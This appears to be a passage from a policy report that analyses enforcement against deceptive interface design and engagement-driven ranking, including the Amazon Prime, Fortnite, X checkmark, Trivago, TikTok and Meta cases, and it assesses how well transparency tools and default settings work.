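Judge John Chun ruled on the first of these duties in September 2025, before the trial. The FTC relied on images showing that Amazon collected billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon replied that it got consent to use those details when it disclosed the terms, an argument that Chun said "miss[ed] the mark", as Courthouse News reported. Amazon also argued that its terms were "ubiquitous" on its site and in its advertisements. Chun concluded that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon"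 on this point, in a passage reproduced in Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*. This was the only violation that a court established, and the FTC could prove it from the order of the screens alone, without a theory of manipulation.

The questions about influence were left to the jury, including whether cancellation was simple if customers had to reconfirm their decision three times. Internal messages would have mattered more on those questions. Employees had called the sign-up tactics "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted enrolments "an unspoken cancer". The FTC was also pursuing individual executives, whose liability depended partly on whether they knew about the practices or were recklessly indifferent to them.

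The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The two remaining executives paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and its spokesman told PBS, in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, that the company had "always followed the law".

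The order requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and make cancelling as accessible as joining. The FTC also had Amazon pay for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds.

Automatic refunds of up to $51 went to people who had joined through a challenged sign-up route and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Relying on low use is a practical answer to a problem from the subscription experiment, where nobody could tell which acceptances the design had caused. But low use is only a rough sign of an unwanted membership, because it misses people who joined by mistake and then used the free delivery, and includes some who joined willingly and forgot about the membership.

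### Purchases in Fortnite

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free game with more than 400 million registered users, and earns money by selling extras such as costumes. In December 2022, the FTC alleged that Fortnite's confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident. Players could be charged for pressing a single button while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load or trying to preview an item.

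Epic also saved card details by default, so children could buy items without a parent doing anything (National Law Review). According to the complaint, if a customer disputed a charge with the card company, Epic locked the account (Scripps News). The customer then lost access to everything else they had paid for.

The FTC relied on the FTC Act's general ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under this test, the agency didn't have to show that Epic had made false statements or intended to cause accidental purchases.

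The FTC had plenty of evidence about what Epic knew, including more than a million complaints from users and repeated warnings from employees. Its complaint quotes a designer who had put the refund link in the settings menu to make it hard to notice. He reported that no player had found it in the latest user test, and asked whether he should make it easier to find. A superior told him it was "perfect where it is at". Regulators rarely have evidence this clear, and it existed only because Epic had tested the design and its staff had discussed the result in writing.

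Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and the FTC made the order final in March 2023. Epic paid another $275 million over children's privacy in a separate case. Under the refund order, Epic can't charge players without their affirmative consent or lock them out for disputing a charge. The FTC had sent players nearly $200 million by mid-2025.

Players made many of these purchases by accident, which makes the case easier than most. A player who never wanted the costume has an obvious complaint, but someone who watches one more video usually wanted to watch it, at least when it started.

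### X's blue checkmark

From 2009, Twitter gave a blue badge to well-known people after confirming who they were. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge to subscribers for $7.99 a month. The checks became much weaker. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) estimates that staff spent an average of at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. But the badge looked almost the same, and clicking on it still opened a window with the words "This account is verified". Users had to click three times and open a separate help page to learn what the badge now meant.

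The Commission fined X €120 million, including €45 million for breaching the ban on deceptive interfaces in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. The rest was for failures involving its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission hasn't published the decision, but the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

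Under the Act's recitals, an interface can be unlawful if it distorts people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". X argued that the European Commission should have tested whether the average European user was likely to be deceived. The Commission replied that such testing would be a disproportionate burden in a straightforward case, because labelling an unverified account as verified is obviously deceptive.

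The Commission had some evidence anyway that users misunderstood the badge. In a survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, more than half of respondents wrongly thought that it still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small, American and recruited soon after the change. Twitter employees had also written a long warning about the risks before the launch. X acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might mistake the badge for proof of identity, yet it told the Commission that it had never researched or tested how people understood it.

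The Commission understated the doubt about whether the deception was obvious. Germany's regulator, after a brief early review, had called X's explanations transparent and noted that the press had often discussed the change. A critic writing for Verfassungsblog (2025) thinks the law should trust users more and finds the checkmark violation much harder to justify than the others. But the Commission replied persuasively to the point about publicity that most of the coverage was in English and had died down by early 2024, so someone who joined X later, or who reads only Polish, would still see a badge next to the word "verified".

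X also argued that users who see a badge aren't making a decision. The Commission interpreted "decision" broadly, to include judging whether an account is authentic. It added that Article 25 shouldn't burden every minor design element, but that this badge mattered because X presents itself as a source of news. By that reasoning, a feed's ordering would be hard to call minor.

The case also involved ranking because X placed subscribers' replies higher, with a larger boost for more expensive subscriptions. The Commission found that users would assume these replies were near the top for the usual reasons, such as engagement, and not because someone had paid. It said this impaired users' ability to judge how relevant and noteworthy the replies were. France's campaign finance authority had already barred candidates from using the boost in the six months before an election because it considered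 the boost undisclosed advertising. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), who write for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue in *Renting credibility* that the real danger lies in how X's algorithm treats the badge.

The Commission gave X 90 working days to end the violation. It said X should stop calling accounts verified without a reliable check, explain the badge more prominently, and stop "misleading algorithmic amplification" of accounts that carry it. The last measure would change the ranking. But the Commission used the amplification to strengthen its finding about the badge, and didn't rule that the amplification would have been unlawful on its own.

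X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, calling the fine regulatory overreach (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). In July, the Commission had accepted X's plan to fix violations (BSS/AFP, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out, and Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026) says the plan is meant to meet transparency requirements. The 2025 decision required such a plan only for the advertising archive and data access, so the plan's approval doesn't settle the dispute over the badge.

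### What the authorities had to prove

| | Amazon Prime | Epic Games | X's checkmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Not needed for the violation the judge found | Not needed, because the FTC alleged unfairness | Yes, the core of the case |
| Lack of consent | Yes, for one ROSCA charge; never decided | Yes, the core of the case | No |
| Obstruction | Yes, for the cancellation charge; never decided | Hidden refunds supported the case; locked accounts were a separate complaint | No, although the distant help page counted against X |
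| Intent | Only for the civil penalty and the executives' liability | No | Only for the fine, where negligence was enough |
| Harm | Not for the ROSCA charges | Yes, substantial and not reasonably avoidable | No separate proof beyond impaired decisions |
| Outcome | One ruling, then a settlement | Settlement | Decision under challenge in court |

No authority had to prove intent to establish a violation. Internal messages made the companies look worse and helped to justify penalties, but the order of Amazon's screens was a violation regardless of what its employees thought.

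In every case, a fair version of the interface was also easy to describe. Amazon could show the terms before asking for a card, Epic could ask players to confirm a purchase, and X could call the badge a subscriber badge. Each company made money from the version it used instead. A feed has no equally obvious fair version, because every order favours something.

The cases are a biased sample of what companies do. Authorities have limited staff and tend to pick cases they expect to win, so they are more likely to pursue a false label or a hidden button than a subtle influence spread across millions of people. This selection may also partly explain why the internal evidence is so strong. Designers may not usually leave such evidence behind, and a practice may be unlawful even if nobody has brought a case about it.

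Even a large settlement can also leave the law unclear. Amazon paid $2.5 billion, but no court decided whether its cancellation process was simple enough, and Epic never had to defend its button design in court. A company may settle to avoid a long trial or bad publicity. A case that ends without a fine is just as hard to interpret. The Commission closed its case over TikTok's advertising archive without a fine because TikTok agreed to change the design. Slaughter and May's *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act* contrasts this outcome with X's.

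### Designs chosen by automated testing

Employees knew about the problem in all three cases. Such knowledge may become less common as companies leave more of the design to software. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* explains that Facebook and Google already let businesses upload a range of advertisements and have a tool run A/B tests (randomised comparisons between versions).

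Suppose the earbud shop sells membership of a delivery club and uses software to test fifty versions of the sign-up page. On a plain page, 5% of visitors sign up. On the winning page, 11% do, largely because the renewal price is in pale grey below the button. Nobody at the shop chose the grey text or noticed it. The software counted sign-ups, so it couldn't distinguish people who wanted the club from people who had missed the price.

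Willis argues in *Deception by Design* that this kind of design process will produce deception unless the law restrains it. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly presume that dark patterns are spreading because companies' private tests have shown they are profitable. Both arguments are about what the process rewards, so neither depends on designers being dishonest.

None of the three cases involved a page chosen by software, but their reasoning would apply fairly well to the shop. ROSCA requires clear disclosure no matter who designed the page. An unfairness case would depend on whether the page caused injury, and Article 25 covers designs that have the effect of deceiving people.

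Penalties would be harder to impose. US law allows civil penalties under ROSCA only if the company knew the practice was unlawful or the circumstances imply that it did, and a fine under the Digital Services Act requires intent or negligence. The shop would have a weak defence if it claimed not to know about the grey text, because it told the software to maximise sign-ups and put the winning page online without reading it. If sign-ups doubled and complaints followed, a careful company would have looked at the page. The Commission counted X's failure to test its badge against the company, which suggests that the Commission wouldn't accept ignorance as an excuse. Individual executives might escape penalties more easily, since no memo would have warned them about the page.

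Automated testing also leaves better evidence than most deceptive design, because the company has measured how much its page changed people's decisions. Luguri and Strahilevitz propose using such tests, with a numerical threshold, to identify unlawful dark patterns. One natural threshold is a doubling of acceptance, above which more than half of those who accepted would not have done so on the plain page. In the shop's case, that is about six out of every eleven members. The mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's own experiment would also have crossed this threshold.

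A numerical rule would need exceptions, because an honest change, such as repairing a broken button or explaining an overlooked benefit, can also double sign-ups. Low use, which the Amazon settlement relied on for automatic refunds, would help distinguish deceptive changes from honest ones, and early cancellations might too.

Companies may also respond by measuring less. X complained that platforms would include less in their risk assessments if the Commission used the assessments against them. The Commission answered that ignoring the assessments would turn them into a formality. Both points have some merit and apply equally to test results. A duty to keep records would help, and Amazon's order includes one covering successive iterations, according to National Law Review.

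### From fixed pages to adaptive systems

The FTC could prove part of its case against Amazon with images because many people saw much the same screens. Software can also choose a different page for each visitor, producing what Susser's *Invisible Influence* calls an adaptive choice architecture. Suppose the shop's software shows the grey price only to people who tend not to read small print. An investigator's screenshot might then look fine, and the shop could truthfully say that most customers saw the price clearly.

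Rules about what a page must contain still work quite well after this change. A regulator could require every version of the shop's page to show the price before asking for a card, and could use software to check thousands of stored pages. Proving that a system misleads particular groups would be harder, because the investigator would need records of what each person saw and did, and a comparison with similar people who saw something else. The Commission described the violations in its X decision as "self-explanatory", and Fabbri suggests that proving the addictive features of TikTok's feed may require investigative tools that the Commission didn't need against X.

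The ideas of consent and obstruction have limited use for ranking systems, because a feed doesn't charge people for scrolling and they can usually close the app. Deception seems more useful, since X's paid replies show that the order of items can mislead people about why something is at the top. The same reasoning would apply almost unchanged if the earbud shop claimed to sort by relevance but secretly favoured pairs that earned it a higher commission.

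A rule against deception would not apply to a feed that openly ranks videos by how long people are likely to watch. Such a feed could keep someone up until three in the morning without misleading her. An American regulator would have to argue that the feed was unfair, which means proving substantial harm that she couldn't reasonably avoid. The company would reply that she could have put down her phone. That reply is stronger than Epic's, because Epic's players didn't know they were about to buy something, but it is weaker if the harm comes from what the feed selected. Although she can stop watching, she can't see which videos the system left out or compare her feed with another it might have shown her.

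## Cases against ranking and recommendation algorithms

Trivago, a website that compares booking sites' prices for the same hotel room, advertised on Australian television that it would help viewers find the cheapest rate. For each hotel, an algorithm chose one offer to highlight, giving significant weight to the fee each booking site paid Trivago per click. A site that charged more for the room could therefore get the highlighted spot by paying Trivago a higher fee. According to Trivago's own data, a cheaper offer than the highlighted one was available in about two-thirds of listings.

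Australia's consumer regulator sued Trivago, and the Federal Court ruled in January 2020 that the company had misled consumers. Trivago lost its appeal later that year, and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. The regulator didn't have to prove that Trivago meant to mislead, because Australian law prohibits conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead, whatever the intent. But it had to establish how the algorithm worked, so the court heard from computer scientists about how much the fees paid by booking sites affected the rankings.

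Trivago's promise made the ranking easy to judge because anyone can check whether an offer is the cheapest. But the ruling didn't forbid Trivago from selling prominent positions. If it had advertised itself as a site where booking companies pay for position, it could probably have kept the same algorithm, and people who clicked on the highlighted offer would have overpaid by just as much.

### National cases about feeds

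In March 2024, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined three TikTok companies a total of €10 million. The case began with videos of the "French scar" challenge, in which teenagers pinched their cheeks hard enough to leave a mark. The authority found that TikTok had monitored such content poorly and hadn't fully applied the guidelines it used to reassure people that the app was safe. It also considered the feed an undue influence on consumers, because TikTok profiled its users and kept showing them similar videos so that they would stay longer and see more advertising.

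TikTok replied that few Italians had searched for the challenge and that it had already made the videos ineligible for its "For You" feed. The search figures are a weak defence because the complaint was about a feed, which shows people things they haven't searched for. The claim that the videos were ineligible is a better defence. The authority imposed a single fine for poor monitoring, a misleading promise of safety and the recommendations, so it is hard to know whether it would have penalised the recommendations alone.

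A Dutch case concerned users' control over how their feeds are ranked. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, as the Digital Services Act requires, but the apps returned to the personalised feed whenever a user closed them or moved to another section. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to remember each Dutch user's choice. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

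The judge ruled against Meta because the design undermined a choice the law guarantees, and didn't have to decide whether the personalised feed harmed anyone. The experiments on defaults support this reasoning, because if the user's choice resets every time the app closes, the company's preferred feed remains the permanent default. Meta appealed, arguing that European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions.

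### The Commission's findings on addictive design

The European Commission's cases rest mainly on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their design and take effective measures against them. The cases don't depend on a broken promise or a lost setting. All the findings below are preliminary, unlike the Commission's decision on X's checkmark.

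The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as addictive features. The Commission thinks TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these could harm its users' physical and mental wellbeing. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thinks constantly rewarding people with new videos can push them into "autopilot mode".

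The European Commission found TikTok's existing tools for limiting use ineffective because users could easily dismiss the time-management prompts and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and adapt its recommender system.

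TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Judging by the €120 million fine on X, the actual penalty could be far smaller.

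The Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and that the company could be fined around $12 billion. The Commission declined to require this default of all traders in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, but it is asking one of the largest companies for it under the DSA, which is already in force.

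Both cases are mostly about how an app delivers videos, not how it chooses them. The Commission asked TikTok in February to adapt its recommender system, but the more detailed objections to the system came nine months later.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to deal with the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. European officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Italy's authority had criticised the same feed in 2024, but as part of a case largely about moderation.

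The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* alleges a loop in which the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, adds that the system treats repeated viewing of videos about weight loss or body image as a sign of interest. It can't distinguish viewers who enjoy a video from those who are upset by it and unable to look away.

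An invented example shows how fast such a loop can work. Suppose 5% of a teenager's feed is about sadness. She watches those videos to the end 80% of the time, and other videos 40% of the time. If the app fills each new batch in proportion to what she finished in the last one, the odds of a sad video double with every batch:

odds after n batches = (1/19) × 2ⁿ

Over five batches, the share of sad videos rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63%. Her tastes haven't changed. She is still twice as likely to finish a sad video as any other, but because the feed responds to that modest difference, most of the videos she sees are now sad. A real feed uses many more signals and would probably mix in other topics, so the growth should be slower and less regular.

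The example also helps explain why the Commission thinks TikTok's remedies don't work. If tapping "not interested" halves the odds once, they return to where they were one batch earlier, and the next batch doubles them again. Officials told Martin that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. According to the Commission, the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's request to see less of something.

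#### Failing to assess the risk

The Commission's first allegation is that TikTok didn't properly assess how its recommendations could lead people into rabbit holes. But in its 2025 risk report, TikTok calls similar videos shown repeatedly "Concentrated Content" and accepts that watching them may affect wellbeing even when each one complies with the rules (analysed in Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

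But TikTok grouped this danger with several others, including social comparison and dangerous challenges, in one category called "Online Engagement Risks". It rated the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk remaining after safeguards as medium. Isola points out that the report gives little information on what users see after a first video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme. Without that information, nobody outside TikTok can work out how the company arrived at its ratings for this risk.

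#### Failing to reduce it

The other alleged failure is that TikTok's safeguards weren't reasonable, proportionate and effective. The main safeguard is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. In the example, a rule that no more than three videos in ten may be about sadness would cap their share at 30%, which is much better than 63% but still six times the share she started with. TikTok's report doesn't disclose how much repetition the company tolerates.

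TikTok supported its medium rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that are allowed to stay up, so removals can't show whether it works. This is the most damaging criticism of TikTok's report, because it doesn't depend on any disputed theory of addiction.

A better test would compare users who have the safeguard with similar users who don't. TikTok seems to have had a group of users without it. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had placed him in a control group of about 10% of its users, from whom it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His death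 doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. But TikTok could measure how much the changes altered people's feeds, and it had to leave some users unprotected to do so.

#### The evidence and the changes sought

Investigators obtained internal documents and data. They also examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health specialists and system designers. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including ones from trends such as "what I eat in a day". An official told Martin that investigators hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. This is plausible, since Amnesty had found a similar pattern from outside using simulated accounts.

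The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok can inspect the case file, but outsiders can't yet judge how many real users enter a rabbit hole or how long they stay. Showing that a feed repeats sad videos is easier than showing that the repetition makes people ill. Because the legal duties concern risks, the Commission doesn't have to identify a teenager whose illness the feed caused, though it might have to under the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

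The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. In the example, ignoring viewing time would keep sad videos at 5% of the feed, unless the teenager also liked or shared them. Likes and shares are engagement signals too, so the loop could return in a weaker form.

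Most people rarely tell an app what they want, so a feed that ignored viewing time might serve them worse. Someone who is grieving may also find videos about sadness comforting and not want a regulator to hide them. These are good reasons to test ignoring viewing time on a random group of users before imposing it on everyone, but weaker reasons to let viewing time override a user who has tapped "not interested", because that user has said what she wants.

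TikTok told the Associated Press that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", and that it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan (2026), *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The statement doesn't include figures on how well those controls work.

As of early December 2026, the Commission hasn't made a final decision. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a decision and a fine. The case could also end in binding commitments, as the one over TikTok's advertising archive did. Officials told Martin that they are also looking at other platforms, and that the investigation directly inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act. The provision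 would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

### American trials over harmful design

American plaintiffs have mostly argued that social media apps are badly designed products that injure young people. In the first case to reach a verdict, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in Los Angeles. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

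Kaley's lawyers had to prove that each remaining company was negligent and that its negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing her harm, according to CPR's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). The lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds and autoplay. Algorithms were also among the features at issue, according to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*. Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she had become addicted and that this had worsened her mental health problems.

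On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent in how they designed or operated their platforms and should have warned users of the danger. Good Morning America reports that jurors split ten to two on every question, one vote more than California requires in a civil case. They held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

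#### What the verdict says about causation

Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). This is a reasonable scientific point, but it only partly answers the legal question, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. Jurors could accept that Kaley had other troubles and still conclude that the apps had made them meaningfully worse.

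Nobody can observe what Kaley's life would have been like without Instagram, so the jury had to decide what was more likely than not from her history, the companies' conduct and the testimony. Courts usually treat individual injuries this way, but the verdict can't be generalised to other teenagers. Scientific American describes the wider research as mixed. Some studies suggest that social media can be addictive in roughly the way gambling is, while others find that young people who use it moderately have higher wellbeing than those who don't use it at all.

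The verdict is also poor evidence about ranking in particular, because jurors assessed whole platforms. They might have reached the same result if Kaley had scrolled endlessly through a chronological feed.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused both companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The second test case in Los Angeles never reached a jury. The plaintiff, a minor from Florida, settled with the other defendants and then dropped the claims against Meta in July. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* reports that observers see these early outcomes mostly as signs of litigation strategy.

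#### Design claims and the content shield

The plaintiffs emphasised scrolling and autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for most content that other people post. If Kaley's lawyers had argued that Instagram harmed her by recommending particular posts, Meta would have had a stronger claim to that protection. Both companies' lawyers objected repeatedly during the trial that the evidence was straying into content.

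The line between design and content is hard to draw for a personalised feed. Endless scrolling is unlikely to keep someone up at night if the videos bore her, so the feature's effect depends partly on what the ranking system selects. If an appeal court insists on a strict separation, plaintiffs could win cases about autoplay but remain largely unable to challenge the selection of videos, which is central to the Commission's November findings. To challenge that selection, they could try relying on the Third Circuit's ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok*, which denied the shield to TikTok's own recommendations.

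#### The states' cases against Meta

State governments relied more on claims of deception. New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and of hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. On 24 March, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found thousands of violations of consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) reports that in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta disputes the verdict and has said it will appeal.

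California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began a trial against Meta in an Oakland federal court on 18 August. They claimed that Meta had broken state consumer law and, alongside other states, that it had illegally collected children's data. In *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Benjamin Zipursky said the core of the consumer claim was that Meta had told people its product was safe while its internal records showed that it knew otherwise.

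The parties settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion.

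The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Teenagers must also have the option of a non-personalised feed, and Meta must accept an independent auditor with wide access to information. The auditor may matter more for ranking than the optional feed, because most people keep the default. The limits on hours would reduce the time teenagers spend with the algorithm without changing what it selects.

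Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the deal leaves its liability undecided. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports a concern that the states won concessions that courts would have struck down if imposed by law. For example, Meta agreed not to show teenagers the number of likes on posts, although the Ninth Circuit had blocked a California provision that hid those counts from minors by default. A company can volunteer for restrictions that a state couldn't impose, but it is less clear that Meta chose freely, since Bansal reports that the company said it could face up to $1.4 trillion in damages.

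More trials are scheduled for February 2027, in cases brought by school districts in Arizona and South Carolina. A Kentucky district's case was to be tried first, but Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled it in May for $27 million.

### Three theories of wrong

Most of these cases accuse the company of lying about its ranking or its product, failing to manage the risks, or building something harmful. Some combine these accusations.

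| | Lying | Failing to manage risks | Building a harmful product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main examples | Trivago, the states' consumer claims against Meta | The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta | The Los Angeles verdict |
| What the accuser must show | A misleading claim or omission | A poor assessment or ineffective safeguards | Unreasonable design or a missing warning, an injury, and a causal link |
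| Must a particular person have suffered harm? | No | No | Yes |
| What would cure the wrong | An accurate claim, or a ranking that matches it | A sound assessment and safeguards that work | A safer design; a warning answers only part of the claim |

The Dutch judgment fits none of these well, because it protected a choice that users already had by law.

Suppose a video app with 60 million users in the EU is entirely honest. It tells users that it ranks videos by predicted watch time, publishes its ranking weights, and offers a chronological feed that stays on once chosen. In its annual risk report, it accurately states that the ranking adds 20 minutes of viewing to the average user's evening and that many heavy users lose sleep.

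The app has hidden nothing, so the accusation of lying fails. The most direct case against it is that it failed to manage risks. Its candid report may satisfy Article 34, but it also shows a serious problem, and Article 35 requires an effective response. Honest documentation would make the Commission's work easier, as TikTok's remarks on "Concentrated Content" did. That could discourage candour, although a company that leaves out a known risk commits the other violation instead.

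The honest app can also face a harmful-product claim. A user who became ill from lost sleep could argue that a reasonable company would have designed the ranking differently, and the risk report would help her prove that the company knew of the risk. The app's warnings would weaken any claim that the company had failed to inform her. She would still have to show that the app was a substantial factor in her own illness, which is far harder than showing that sleep fell across millions of users.

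If the app had 20 million EU users instead of 60 million, Articles 34 and 35 wouldn't apply, and the injured user's claim could be the main legal check on the ranking. The law offers even less protection if the app steers people's opinions or purchases without injuring anyone. A personal injury claim would then fail, and the Commission could act only against a very large platform, and only if it was prepared to call the change a systemic risk. The Commission could justify that fairly easily for lost sleep, but for a small shift in views on Ukraine, it would first have to explain why the shift was a harm.

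## Whether the available oversight tools work

Companies can comply with many oversight duties without changing what their ranking systems show people. A platform can publish an explanation that nobody reads, or pass an audit that checks only whether a setting exists. Judging a tool requires evidence of its effect on feeds or behaviour, which is much scarcer than evidence of compliance.

### Labels and explanations

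Labels seem to work best when they are specific. In the chatbot experiments, showing people the chatbot's exact instructions made it less persuasive, but vaguer warnings and labels had little effect. A notice that AI ranks a feed is closer to the vaguer warnings, because it doesn't show what the feed left out.

Explanations of individual recommendations are more specific, but they can be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

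Platforms also have to explain how their ranking works overall. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), they now disclose the main parameters, but many give too little detail about the weights. These explanations appear in terms and conditions, which few people read, and even a careful reader couldn't use them to predict her feed. They are probably more useful to regulators, who can test a public statement about a ranking, as Australia's regulator did with Trivago's promise of the cheapest rate. An agent's explanation is easier for its user to check. If an agent says it bought the cheapest earbuds that fit a user's phone, she can compare that with what she asked for.

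### Opt-outs, choice screens and defaults

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but it doesn't require them to publish how many people use it. About a quarter of the people in the 2023 experiment on X, where the chronological feed has its own tab, were using that feed beforehand. They were paid volunteers, so the share among all users may differ. Other apps make the option harder to find. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* reports limited access to non-profiled feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

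According to the Court of Appeal Amsterdam's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta says it made the changes ordered by the Dutch court on 6 January 2026, although technical faults delayed them for about 4% of users. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) says the redesign was for Dutch users. Meta could therefore compare them with users in neighbouring countries to measure how many more people keep the non-profiled feed when the app remembers their choice.

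Lawsuits in the United States have produced better figures for other controls. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, collected these from court filings and expert reports:

| Control | How it starts | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's daily screen-time reminder | On by default | 77–91% |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | The user turns it on | About 1.5% |
| TikTok's sleep reminders | The user turns it on | 0.7–1.8% |
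| Meta's break reminders | The user turns it on | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram's "Not Interested" tool | The user selects unwanted content | 0.029% |

The plaintiffs' side selected most of this material, and the companies haven't had a full opportunity to answer it. Still, the gap between the first row and the others is too large to dismiss. The gap doesn't mean that people have no interest in such tools, since between 20% and 59% of TikTok users in various surveys wanted more help managing their time. But only 37% knew about the existing tools, and one expert counted seven steps to change the settings.

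A default setting can reach nearly all users and still have little effect. In TikTok's own randomised tests, its screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Users it estimated to be under 15 averaged about 104 minutes a day, so the reduction was roughly a tenth. TikTok's leadership had decided in advance to accept a reduction of up to 5% in time spent by groups such as minors and heavy users.

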